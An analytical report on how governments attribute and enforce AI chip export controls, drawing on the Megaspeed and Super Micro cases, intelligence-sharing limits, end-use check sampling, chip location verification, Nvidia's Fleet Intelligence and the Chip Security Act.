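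The government explained this problem when it brought a separate case in February 2025. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that American suppliers had sent to companies in Singapore and that then went to Malaysia. Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* reports that prosecutors put the sums at about $250 million for two of the men and $140 million for the third. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said that an anonymous tip had started the investigation and that no foreign government had asked for it. The police thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips and might have travelled on from Malaysia, but they could not tell. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," Shanmugam said in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

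He had therefore asked two governments for help. American suppliers would have records of what the buyers had told them, and Malaysia might know whether the servers had left the country. Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it was trying to find out whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment* reported the next day.

In July 2026, prosecutors in the fraud case brought further charges against four individuals and also charged four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). The prosecutors allege that three of the individuals made false statements to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

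In the Megaspeed inquiry too, the police wanted information about Super Micro. The ministry said the company had given "limited cooperation" and that Singapore had repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help since September 2025, with little result. Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer, but Singapore's inquiry covers several companies. In April 2026 Shanmugam also told parliament that the United States had not approached Singapore to share information about any Singaporean involvement in the Super Micro indictment (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026).

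The US government has not answered the complaint in detail. The State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to its March announcement of the Super Micro charges, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. A Singaporean minister and the US deputy secretary of state discussed Megaspeed in Washington in mid-November and agreed to keep talking.

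Only one side has described these requests, and neither has published them. They may have been too vague to act on. But Singapore seems to have wanted a company's business records, which are usually much easier to share than a spy's report, so the need to protect intelligence sources is a poor explanation for this refusal.

A better explanation may be that American prosecutors were secretly building their own case. In 2025 Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder whom they later charged, was still a senior executive and board member. If the Justice Department had pressed the company to help Singapore, he might have learned what investigators were looking for. This is a guess, and it is a much weaker explanation for the silence after March 2026, when prosecutors unsealed the charges.

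Each government would also have had reason to worry about what was in the other's files. Singapore's prosecutors say buyers lied to Super Micro, while American prosecutors say people associated with Super Micro helped to arrange false paperwork. Nobody has said that the two cases involve the same sales, but if some did overlap, the defendants in Singapore would want to know whether the Super Micro staff who received their statements had believed them.

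### Malaysia and Indonesia

Many of the servers went next to Malaysia, which was slow to start a formal investigation. On 10 November 2026 its trade minister said that nobody had given his ministry evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law, and that the ministry would consider credible evidence or a formal foreign request. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* also reports that Megaspeed had cited Malaysian, American and Nvidia inspections in December 2025 as finding no sign of illicit transfers.

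Three days later the ministry said that its visits had been routine and had never cleared anyone. It was now working with customs officers to find out whether chips had left the country, and was in close contact with Singapore and the United States, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. If the governments had exchanged their inspection notes in 2025, each would have known how little the others had checked, and Megaspeed's claim would have been less convincing.

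Malaysian law also limits what its officials can do with a tip. Importing AI chips required no permit, and exporting powerful American ones has required one only since July 2025. If the United States proved that a company had shipped H100s from Johor to China in March 2025, that would establish a breach of American law. Malaysia could act only if the shipment broke another Malaysian rule, such as the ban on giving customs false information.

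Indonesia gave the United States more practical help. Early in 2026, its police searched the premises of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found no GPUs, and server racks there seemed never to have been unpacked, according to a senior official cited in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). He alleged that much of Megaspeed's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet.

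The official was anonymous, and police leaders declined to comment or did not reply. The search alone suggests only that the chips were not in that place on that day. It is more useful alongside shipping records from ImportGenius, a trade-data company, which list the subsidiary's imports of Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026. The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request, Find Empty Server Racks* describes the records, which Reuters reviewed. If the hardware arrived and was missing from the site, investigators can reasonably ask the company where it went, though it may have gone to another Indonesian data centre. The allegation about China still depends on the unnamed official.

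### The alleged link to Chinese intelligence

American agencies also collected intelligence on Alice Huang, whose affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), led to his brief resignation in November 2026. A classified memo drafted for senior officials in spring 2026 cited intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) had recruited her. Infobae's *La mayor agencia de espionaje china reclutó a una mujer cuyo objetivo* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, says her alleged task was to gather information about Jensen Huang, and perhaps to encourage Nvidia to lobby for chip sales to China. Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang Had Ties to China’s Intelligence Network* reports that the memo did not definitively call her a spy.

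Officials agreed on the basic facts but disagreed about what they meant. According to Reuters' *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, the FBI assessed that the intelligence did not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA saw no clear sign that she had held or passed on sensitive national security information, but did not rule out new evidence. Some officials considered her contacts with the MSS a sign of cooperation in themselves. CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reports that intelligence officials told congressional staff that the contacts went back at least to spring 2025, and that nothing yet indicated the MSS had specifically told her to collect information on Jensen Huang.

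The Chinese foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely groundless", according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Reuters could not reach Alice Huang.

The FBI's caution seems reasonable on the public evidence. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, so a well-connected Chinese executive might have such contacts whether or not the MSS had recruited her. The contacts are therefore weak evidence of recruitment.

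Even proof that she was an agent would not make Megaspeed's chip purchases an act of the Chinese state, because Article 8 requires a link between the state and the purchases themselves. The task described in the memo concerned information and lobbying. The CIA's other reporting on her may be more relevant. One of Reuters' sources said it focused mainly on her role at Megaspeed and the company's diversion of chips to China, but the agency has not published any of it.

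Sharing the memo within the government did not lead to quick action either. CBS News lists the commerce secretary, whose department oversees the Entity List, among the memo's recipients. BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and needed only reasonable cause to propose a listing, yet it waited until late November 2026. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and that Reuters had reported in June that the government was holding off on listing DeepSeek. More intelligence from Singapore would probably not have made the government act sooner.

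### Why governments hold back

When agencies withhold intelligence, it is usually because the recipient might work out where it came from. US agencies reportedly monitored Alice Huang's electronic communications for at least a year. If an agency had overheard her discussing a shipment and told the police in Singapore, a detective who asked her about it could have revealed that someone was listening. She and everyone she dealt with might then have changed phones.

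Intelligence services usually share information on the condition that the recipient not pass it on or use it publicly without the originator's consent. Singapore's police could therefore have learned from shared intelligence exactly what had happened to the servers and still been unable to charge anyone.

Secret material is also hard to use in court. In American federal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. If the judge finds the summary inadequate and the government refuses to release the document, the judge can dismiss the charge, so an agency may prefer not to share the material in the first place.

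Some information is confidential without being secret in this sense. Export licence applications contain prices, customers and technical details, so American law keeps them from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Grand jury rules restrict what prosecutors may reveal about an investigation, although a court can let them share material with a foreign prosecutor for use in a criminal case. These rules generally do not stop a company from handing over its own business records, so Super Micro could have helped Singapore more even if the Justice Department could not, though the company's lawyers may have advised against it.

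Governments investigate different offences. BIS investigates whether a controlled chip went to a forbidden user, Singapore whether someone made a false statement, and Malaysia whether a shipment had the right permit. A file that is nearly complete for one country's case may therefore lack a document that is essential to another's.

### Ways round these limits

A government can share its conclusions and some supporting facts while keeping the source secret. This evidence is stronger if outsiders can check the underlying intelligence, as they did in the investigation of flight MH17. The United States let a Dutch counter-terrorism prosecutor and the Dutch military intelligence service examine its secret data on the missile's path, then wrote a report that the prosecution could put in its criminal file. The court had to trust people who had seen material it could not see, but those people did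 not work for the government making the claim. The United States could let a cleared Singaporean prosecutor examine intelligence on Megaspeed in the same way.

Mutual legal assistance is usually better than intelligence sharing for obtaining business records. One government formally asks another for documents or testimony, and the second government uses its own courts and police to obtain them. Prosecutors can then use the evidence openly. Malaysia and the United States have had a treaty on this since 2009. However, requests often take many months, and a country can usually refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. Singapore's decision to prosecute fraud makes refusal less likely, because lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime almost everywhere, while few countries punish a breach of American chip rules.

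Joint investigation teams go further by letting police and prosecutors from several countries build a single case file. The MH17 team included the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. A chip team might include the United States, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. Its members could compare the serial numbers a supplier shipped with those on Malaysian customs forms in an afternoon instead of exchanging letters for a year. But anything in the shared file may have to go to defence lawyers in every country that brings charges, so members may withhold their best material. China is also unlikely to join, and the last part of the trail would be there.

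Liaison officers cost less and can prevent simple duplication. An American officer in Singapore could have asked the local police in early 2025 whether they were interested in Megaspeed. But BIS has long stationed an export control officer there, so a missing contact probably doesn't explain the four months of ignorance. A liaison officer can pass on only what headquarters permits.

### Evidence in private hands

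Private companies hold much of the information that governments want from one another. The table applies this to the Lantern case.

| Who has the evidence | What it could add | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The server maker | Which serial numbers Harbour bought, and any later repair requests | Customer confidentiality and fear of its own liability |
| Harbour's bank | Who paid for the servers | Bank secrecy; the payer may be another shell company |
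| The data-centre operator in Johor | Whether the servers were ever switched on | The operator may be part of the scheme |
| A trade-data company | Shipments into and out of each port | False descriptions on the original forms |
| An employee of Lantern | Who knew where the chips came from | Fear of dismissal or prosecution |

BIS can demand records from Nvidia without asking any other government. It did so in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. According to The Legal 500, the joint statement does not give the company's reasons. Nvidia may have found something in its files or may just have been cautious about a customer under investigation. Knowing about the listing would have usefully warned Singapore and Malaysia, but the US departments announced it only 17 months later. Singapore's police had to rely largely on a supplier's goodwill for records held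 in California.

Banks can see connections that a sales file leaves out. CNBC reported that Alibaba had secretly financed much of Speedmatrix through shell companies, according to Chakraborty. Bank records could test this claim by showing where the money came from. Alibaba has denied diverting restricted chips, and financing a data centre does not prove that its chips went to China. But ownership by a Chinese company could have meant that the chips needed an American licence. US banks report suspicious payments to a Treasury unit, and since November 2023 they have been able to mark reports that may involve evasion of export controls anywhere in the world. These reports are confidential and serve as leads, so prosecutors still have to obtain the underlying bank records to prove anything in court.

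Lenders may also learn about a company's plans before regulators do. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that 68.4 megawatts of capacity once meant for Megaspeed at a Malaysian site had gone to another customer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Business Times. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling, that capacity could have powered about 45,000 H100s. An investigator who knew this could ask where Megaspeed planned to put the chips instead. Megaspeed might have found space elsewhere or ordered fewer chips.

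Research groups can compile public records without a subpoena and publish their findings for any government to use. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit, does this with company registers and trade data. In September 2016, C4ADS and South Korea's Asan Institute published a study of a Chinese trading group in the border city of Dandong that did business with North Korea. A week later, the Justice Department unsealed charges against one of the group's companies. Prosecutors were already working on the case, so the study probably did not prompt it, but it let outsiders check part of the accusation. Similar work on chips is harder because importers can hide an Nvidia server under a description such as "computer parts".

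Insiders may know things that none of these records show. An anonymous tip began Singapore's fraud case. Informants have more reason to come forward with documents if they expect a reward. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. For a fine as large as Cadence's $95 million civil penalty, the informant would receive between $9.5 million and $28.5 million.

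A whistleblower reward paid out of fines could tempt an accountant at a large server company to report diversion. It would do less to expose a broker such as Harbour, which could close before paying any fine. A Lantern employee in Hangzhou would risk prosecution under Chinese secrecy laws, and might gain nothing if BIS could not collect money from Lantern. Defence lawyers would also tell a jury that the witness stood to gain millions of dollars from a guilty verdict. The reward would therefore help most in exposing diversion by companies with assets in the United States, and least in proving what a Chinese developer's leaders knew.

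### How inspectors checked intelligence on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has long had to judge intelligence supplied by governments with a stake in the outcome. In 2005 it received documents about alleged Iranian research on nuclear weapons. The collection came to more than a thousand pages, and over ten member states eventually contributed information. Iran said the documents were forgeries.

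The inspectors compared the material with procurement records, satellite images and Iran's own statements to them. They also interviewed people outside Iran, including a member of the smuggling network that had supplied its nuclear programme. In November 2011 the agency judged the information credible overall because the technical details, names and dates from different sources agreed. Its final assessment, in December 2015, was narrower than some of the original accusations. The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some activities afterwards, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

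This method has two weaknesses. The states that supplied many of the documents barred the agency from giving Iran copies, so Iran could not examine them properly for signs of forgery. Inspectors also needed access to the places the documents described. They asked to visit a building at the Parchin military site in early 2012 but got samples from it only in September 2015, after satellite images had shown extensive work there.

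Investigators of chip smuggling could compare sources in the same way, checking an intercepted conversation about a shipment against Nvidia's sales records, Malaysian customs data and a bank transfer. But they would have no equivalent of the Parchin samples, because no international inspectorate has the right to enter a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The comparison also works only if the sources are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a ministry ordered Lantern's chips, or odds of 1 to 4. A report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50 per cent. Two more reports of the same quality, from independent sources, would raise them to 64 to 4, or about 94 per cent. If three governments are repeating the same informant, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. Analysts can easily count one informant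 several times when governments hide their sources from one another, because nobody can tell whether two reports come from the same person.

### The aluminium tubes

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies had good information about a purchase but misunderstood its purpose. Iraq had tried to buy up to 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan in 2001. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They pointed to the metal's strength, the exact dimensions Iraq had specified and the secrecy of the order.

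Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes matched the size of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made, and their walls were thicker than a good centrifuge would need. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented. But the national intelligence estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's view and attributed it to most agencies.

IAEA inspectors then visited the places where Iraq made the rockets, questioned staff and studied documents. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency's head told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets. The US Senate's 2004 inquiry also concluded that the available information had pointed to rockets.

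The agency had even less difficulty with documents that supposedly recorded an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger. The United States gave it copies in February 2003, and inspectors soon found errors showing that the documents were forged. Germany passed on an Iraqi defector's stories about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which he later admitted he had invented, but would not let the CIA interview him before the war. Recipients who get the original document or access to the source can find errors that might spread if they received only a summary.

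The secrecy of Iraq's order misled analysts because UN sanctions gave Iraq a reason to hide purchases for rockets as well as for centrifuges. Similarly, an AI developer might use a front company to buy smuggled chips or to hide a lawful expansion from its competitors. The unopened boxes at Speedmatrix could also indicate either smuggling or a delayed data centre. Malaysian customs records of what later left the site would help to decide between these explanations, but a second agency's report that it had also heard about the boxes would not.

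## What can end-use checks and chip location verification prove?

The simplest way to find out whether a company still has its chips is to visit and count them. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. Location verification is newer and needs no visit. A server sends a signal to a chip, and the delay before the reply gives the maximum distance between them. Both methods mainly address diversion, the first link of the attribution chain. Neither identifies the developer using the chips, so some researchers want inspectors to check the computing work as well as the hardware.

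### How an end-use check works

BIS checks that the buyer is genuine before it approves an export (a pre-licence check) and inspects the goods after delivery (a post-shipment verification). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how post-shipment verifications work. Specialists at BIS search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. They refer the ones they select to an export control officer, who visits the end user to confirm that the goods are there and that the company is using them as intended. For servers, the officer would compare the serial numbers on the machines with those in the export papers.

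The specialist then recommends one of three ratings to a supervisor. "Favourable" means the end user is complying with the rules. "Unfavourable" means something is wrong, such as goods diverted elsewhere. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or nobody could find it. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, BIS is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list so that later licence applications get closer screening. An unfavourable rating should also start a preliminary investigation.

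The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and only 54 were pre-licence checks. Export control officers stationed abroad made about 88 per cent of the visits. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that there were only 12 of these officers in June 2025. If that number held all year, each made about 135 visits, or more than one every two working days, including travel. That would not leave time to spend a week counting servers at each site. The report to Congress does not give the number of checks that involved AI chips.

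The number of officers has since grown. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts it at 25 and says the 2027 budget request would raise it to more than 65. BIS asked for $450 million in total, up from $235 million in 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Torres Trade Law's summary says enforcement would get $301 million of this, up from $122 million.

More visits will help only if BIS acts on the results. The inspector general examined 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open. Officers had never made 23 of the visits. In 13 cases, specialists had not put companies with bad results on the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. An earlier audit of controls on Russia and Belarus found that supervisors had not received evidence collected during inspections and that BIS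 had no documented process for end-use checks (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026)). These gaps are a serious weakness if a case goes to court, because a prosecutor needs the officer's photographs and list of serial numbers and can do little with a one-word rating.

### Permission and refusal

BIS has no police powers abroad, so its officers need the host government's permission and the company's cooperation to carry out a check. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials accompany the BIS officer. The Chinese government therefore always knows about a check in advance, and the company usually does too.

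If BIS can't complete a check, it can put the company on the Unverified List, a public list of parties whose good faith it could not confirm. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions to supply the company. For goods that need no licence, they must first get a signed statement about how the company will use them. Listing is not a finding of wrongdoing, and BIS can remove the company after a successful check. A Chinese buyer of H200s loses little directly, because it needs a licence anyway, but the listing will make its application look worse.

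In October 2022 BIS introduced a stricter policy for governments that block checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days, to the Entity List. Post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in the 2022 fiscal year to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024. The policy probably contributed to the rise, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions in that period, which would have raised the number anyway.

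Even 174 checks covered only about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong. The low coverage matters less because most exports are harmless and BIS looks for the risky ones. The larger problem in chip cases is that smugglers usually declare a destination outside China, so BIS has to check sites in countries such as Malaysia to discover that servers are missing.

A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of diversion, because the company may be protecting its designs or obeying its own government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that inspectors could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the rules could make refusal itself a breach. The second option is easier to defend for chips, because if a licence requires the buyer to admit inspectors, BIS can cancel it after a refusal without claiming to know where the chips went. BIS has already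 put companies on the Entity List for evading end-use checks, one of the reasons Export Compliance Daily gives for a round of 26 additions.

### What 20 serial numbers can prove

An officer at a large data centre can't inspect every server but can choose some at random from the inventory and ask to see them. If a share *f* of the servers is missing and the officer asks for *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

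1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the servers are missing, 20 checks have about a 99.7 per cent chance of finding at least one missing server (1 − 0.75²⁰). If 5 per cent are missing, the chance is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

| Share of servers missing | Chance of finding a gap in 20 checks | In 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

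A short visit is therefore very likely to expose a company that has shipped out much of its stock, but it can easily miss the removal of a few racks. Even a small loss can matter, because at a site with 2,000 servers of eight chips each, 5 per cent is 100 servers, or 800 chips, as many as Harbour bought in the Lantern example. If all 20 servers checked are present, the officer can be 95 per cent confident only that less than about 14 per cent of the inventory is missing. Once an officer has flown to Johor, checking 60 servers would improve on this with little extra effort.

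Checking a larger sample of servers on each visit doesn't help at sites BIS never visits. If BIS visited one data centre in ten at random, a company that had shipped out a quarter of its servers would face about a 10 per cent chance of discovery. The real chance depends on how well BIS chooses its targets, which nobody outside the agency can measure.

If an end-use check finds a server missing, the server might be away for repair or in another building, or a clerk might have copied its serial number wrongly. The absence becomes good evidence of diversion if the company has no record of the move.

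### Copied labels and staged equipment

The formula assumes that the officer always notices when a server is missing. That assumption fails if the company has put a copied label on another machine. Let *q* be the chance that the officer recognises a stand-in. The chance of finding a gap becomes:

1 − (1 − *f* × *q*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the servers are missing and the officer has a 10 per cent chance of recognising each stand-in, checking 20 servers finds at least one stand-in only about 40 per cent of the time. If the stand-ins fool the officer every time, *q* is zero and so is the chance of detection, however many servers the officer examines. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to fool inspectors in this way. A company could also borrow real servers from another site for the day of the visit.

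The host can prepare such deceptions because it has time and often influences what the officer sees. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the draft Act refers to "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. The criticism is sound, since a company that knows the date can fill the racks the night before.

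Several other measures would make the calculation meaningful again. The officer could choose servers from the manufacturer's sales records instead of the company's inventory, and have staff switch them on. A genuine recent chip can use its secret key to sign a random number that the officer supplies, which an empty box with a convincing label can't do. Visiting all of a company's sites on the same day would stop it from having the same servers counted twice.

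Seals and cameras could cover the time between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and set up cameras to ensure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately, because the method needs no new technology. However, the host government must let inspectors in, and China's present arrangement leaves little room for surprise visits.

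### Timing a chip's reply

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server can send a random number to a chip, have the chip sign and return it, and measure how long this takes. The signal travels both ways, so:

maximum distance = delay × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much nearer, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. With servers in several cities, an investigator can draw a circle around each and narrow the chip's location to the area where all the circles overlap.

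In the Lantern case, a server in Singapore could receive a reply from Johor in a few milliseconds. Inner Mongolia is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a genuine reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply would rule out Inner Mongolia and the rest of mainland China. If the server were in Hanoi, a 10-millisecond reply would not rule out mainland China, because Guangzhou is less than 1,000 kilometres from Hanoi.

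A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since congestion or a long cable route could delay the reply from a chip that had never moved. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may be off, broken or on a network without internet access. A smuggler would presumably stop a diverted chip from replying, and the system would then list it as missing but would not show that it was in China. Location verification is better at clearing honest owners than at proving diversion, and clearing them lets BIS send its few officers to the sites where chips don't reply.

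Scher and Thiergart say the main security problem is protecting the chip's private key. Anyone who extracted the key could sign replies from a computer in Johor while the chip was used in China. Without the key, they would have to forward each question to the real chip, which would only make the reply slower. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how hard the key is to extract, and a state laboratory is more likely to manage it than a broker. Scher and Thiergart say chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on the method.

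### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia began offering location and monitoring software before any law required it. In December 2025, it called the software optional and said that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will continue its own site visits after shipment.

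The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description, the agent sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud service and can't change the server's settings. It can also perform attestation, in which a GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. A successful result shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

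Attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on Hopper chips, which include the H100s in many smuggling cases and the H200s that the United States may now license for China. Attestation also doesn't locate a chip by itself. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software assesses location from server data and communication delays, but the technical description doesn't explain any such test. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how it will verify location during BIS audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

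The 100,000 GPUs are a poor test of how well the software catches smugglers, because their owners chose to install it. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outsiders can look for flaws, but each copy runs on a machine the customer controls. Hiring a team to try to fake a location would be more informative than adding more willing users.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the bill as introducing "geotracking requirements". ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. The reports differ because the committee text that Rehman quotes requires a "chip security mechanism",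 which could be a location signal or an on-site audit, and the Commerce Department would decide which. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

Accounts also differ on how far the bill has got, partly because Congress has been considering several chip bills at once. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this one 42 to 0 in March 2026. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a different bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which deals with rewards for whistleblowers. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that in late November the House's version of the annual defence bill still had no provisions comparable to the Senate's proposed chip export ban.

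Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed people, that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to put the Chip Security Act into the final defence bill. The bill had not passed when Eastland wrote, but the measure is likely to become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

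The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They didn't put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm it. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible. "Untested" is still a fair description, because nobody has published a test against a determined smuggler.

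A second objection is that restrictions will drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a reasonable warning about heavy licensing, but Huawei's sales are weaker evidence against location checks because American controls and Chinese policy both limit what Nvidia can sell in China.

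The burden on honest buyers elsewhere may be modest. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a server supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new licensing rules were time-consuming, but that his company would readily install Nvidia's software if it helped customers get approval. He speaks for only one supplier, but his comments suggest that faster licences could make up for much of the inconvenience.

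Customers may also fear that a chip that reports its location could leak other information or let someone disable it remotely. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. A signed reply needs neither an off switch nor access to the customer's data, so a narrowly written rule could avoid most of this risk. Such a rule might not persuade a foreign government that already distrusted American chips.

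### Malaysia's permits

Malaysia relies on paperwork to control where chips go next. Since July 2025, it has required permits under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for the export, trans-shipment and transit of powerful American AI chips. If a company knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse goods that aren't on Malaysia's own list of controlled items, the Act requires it to notify the authorities at least 30 days before the goods leave.

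Harbour would have broken Malaysian law if it had shipped its servers from Johor without a permit in August 2025. The disclosure rule puts more pressure on a freight agent who sees a false description, because the agent takes a risk by staying silent. It is less useful against Harbour, which is unlikely to report itself.

Both rules apply when chips leave Malaysia. They don't give officials a list of the chips that should still be there, so an inspector in Johor would need records from BIS or the manufacturer. The United States has required licences for chip exports to Malaysia since November 2026, which should give inspectors better records if BIS shares them. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Johor doesn't need a Malaysian export permit, because the chips stay in the country.

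### What location leaves out

If Harbour's servers had stayed in Johor and Lantern had rented all 800 chips over the internet, every serial number would have matched and every chip would have replied within a few milliseconds while Lantern trained its model. A perfect location system would have shown that Harbour had not diverted the chips, but it would have provided no information about Lantern.

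An investigator would still know from a chip's location which operator to question. The operator's contracts, payments and technical records may identify the customer. The American remote-access rule already relies on operators to screen their customers, and many cloud companies collect such information anyway. To identify the customer behind a front company, the operator also has to find out who owns the company and who pays its bills.

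Usage records can show which account used which chips, and for how long. The technology is mature because cloud companies need these records for billing, but an operator can alter or delete them. Independent readings make tampering harder to hide. For example, if a bill shows that 800 chips were idle in August but Fleet Intelligence recorded high power use all month, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

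Neither kind of record shows what the customer was computing. A customer may have used 800 chips to train a language model, to run an existing one, or to predict the weather. Workload verification is meant to establish which, ideally without exposing the customer's code or data.

### Accounting for chip-hours

One approach is compute accounting. An operator declares all the work its chips have done, and an inspector checks enough of it to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

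A data centre with 8,000 chips provides 8,000 × 24 × 30 = 5.76 million chip-hours in 30 days. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million to train V3. If inspectors can verify 80 per cent of the work, 1.15 million hours remain unexplained, which is too few to train another V3 on similar chips. After 90 days at the same rate, 3.46 million hours are unexplained, which is enough to hide a V3-sized run. Inspectors therefore have to verify a larger share of the work when they cover a longer period. Better algorithms would also reduce the hours needed, so verifying a share that is sufficient this year may not be enough next year.

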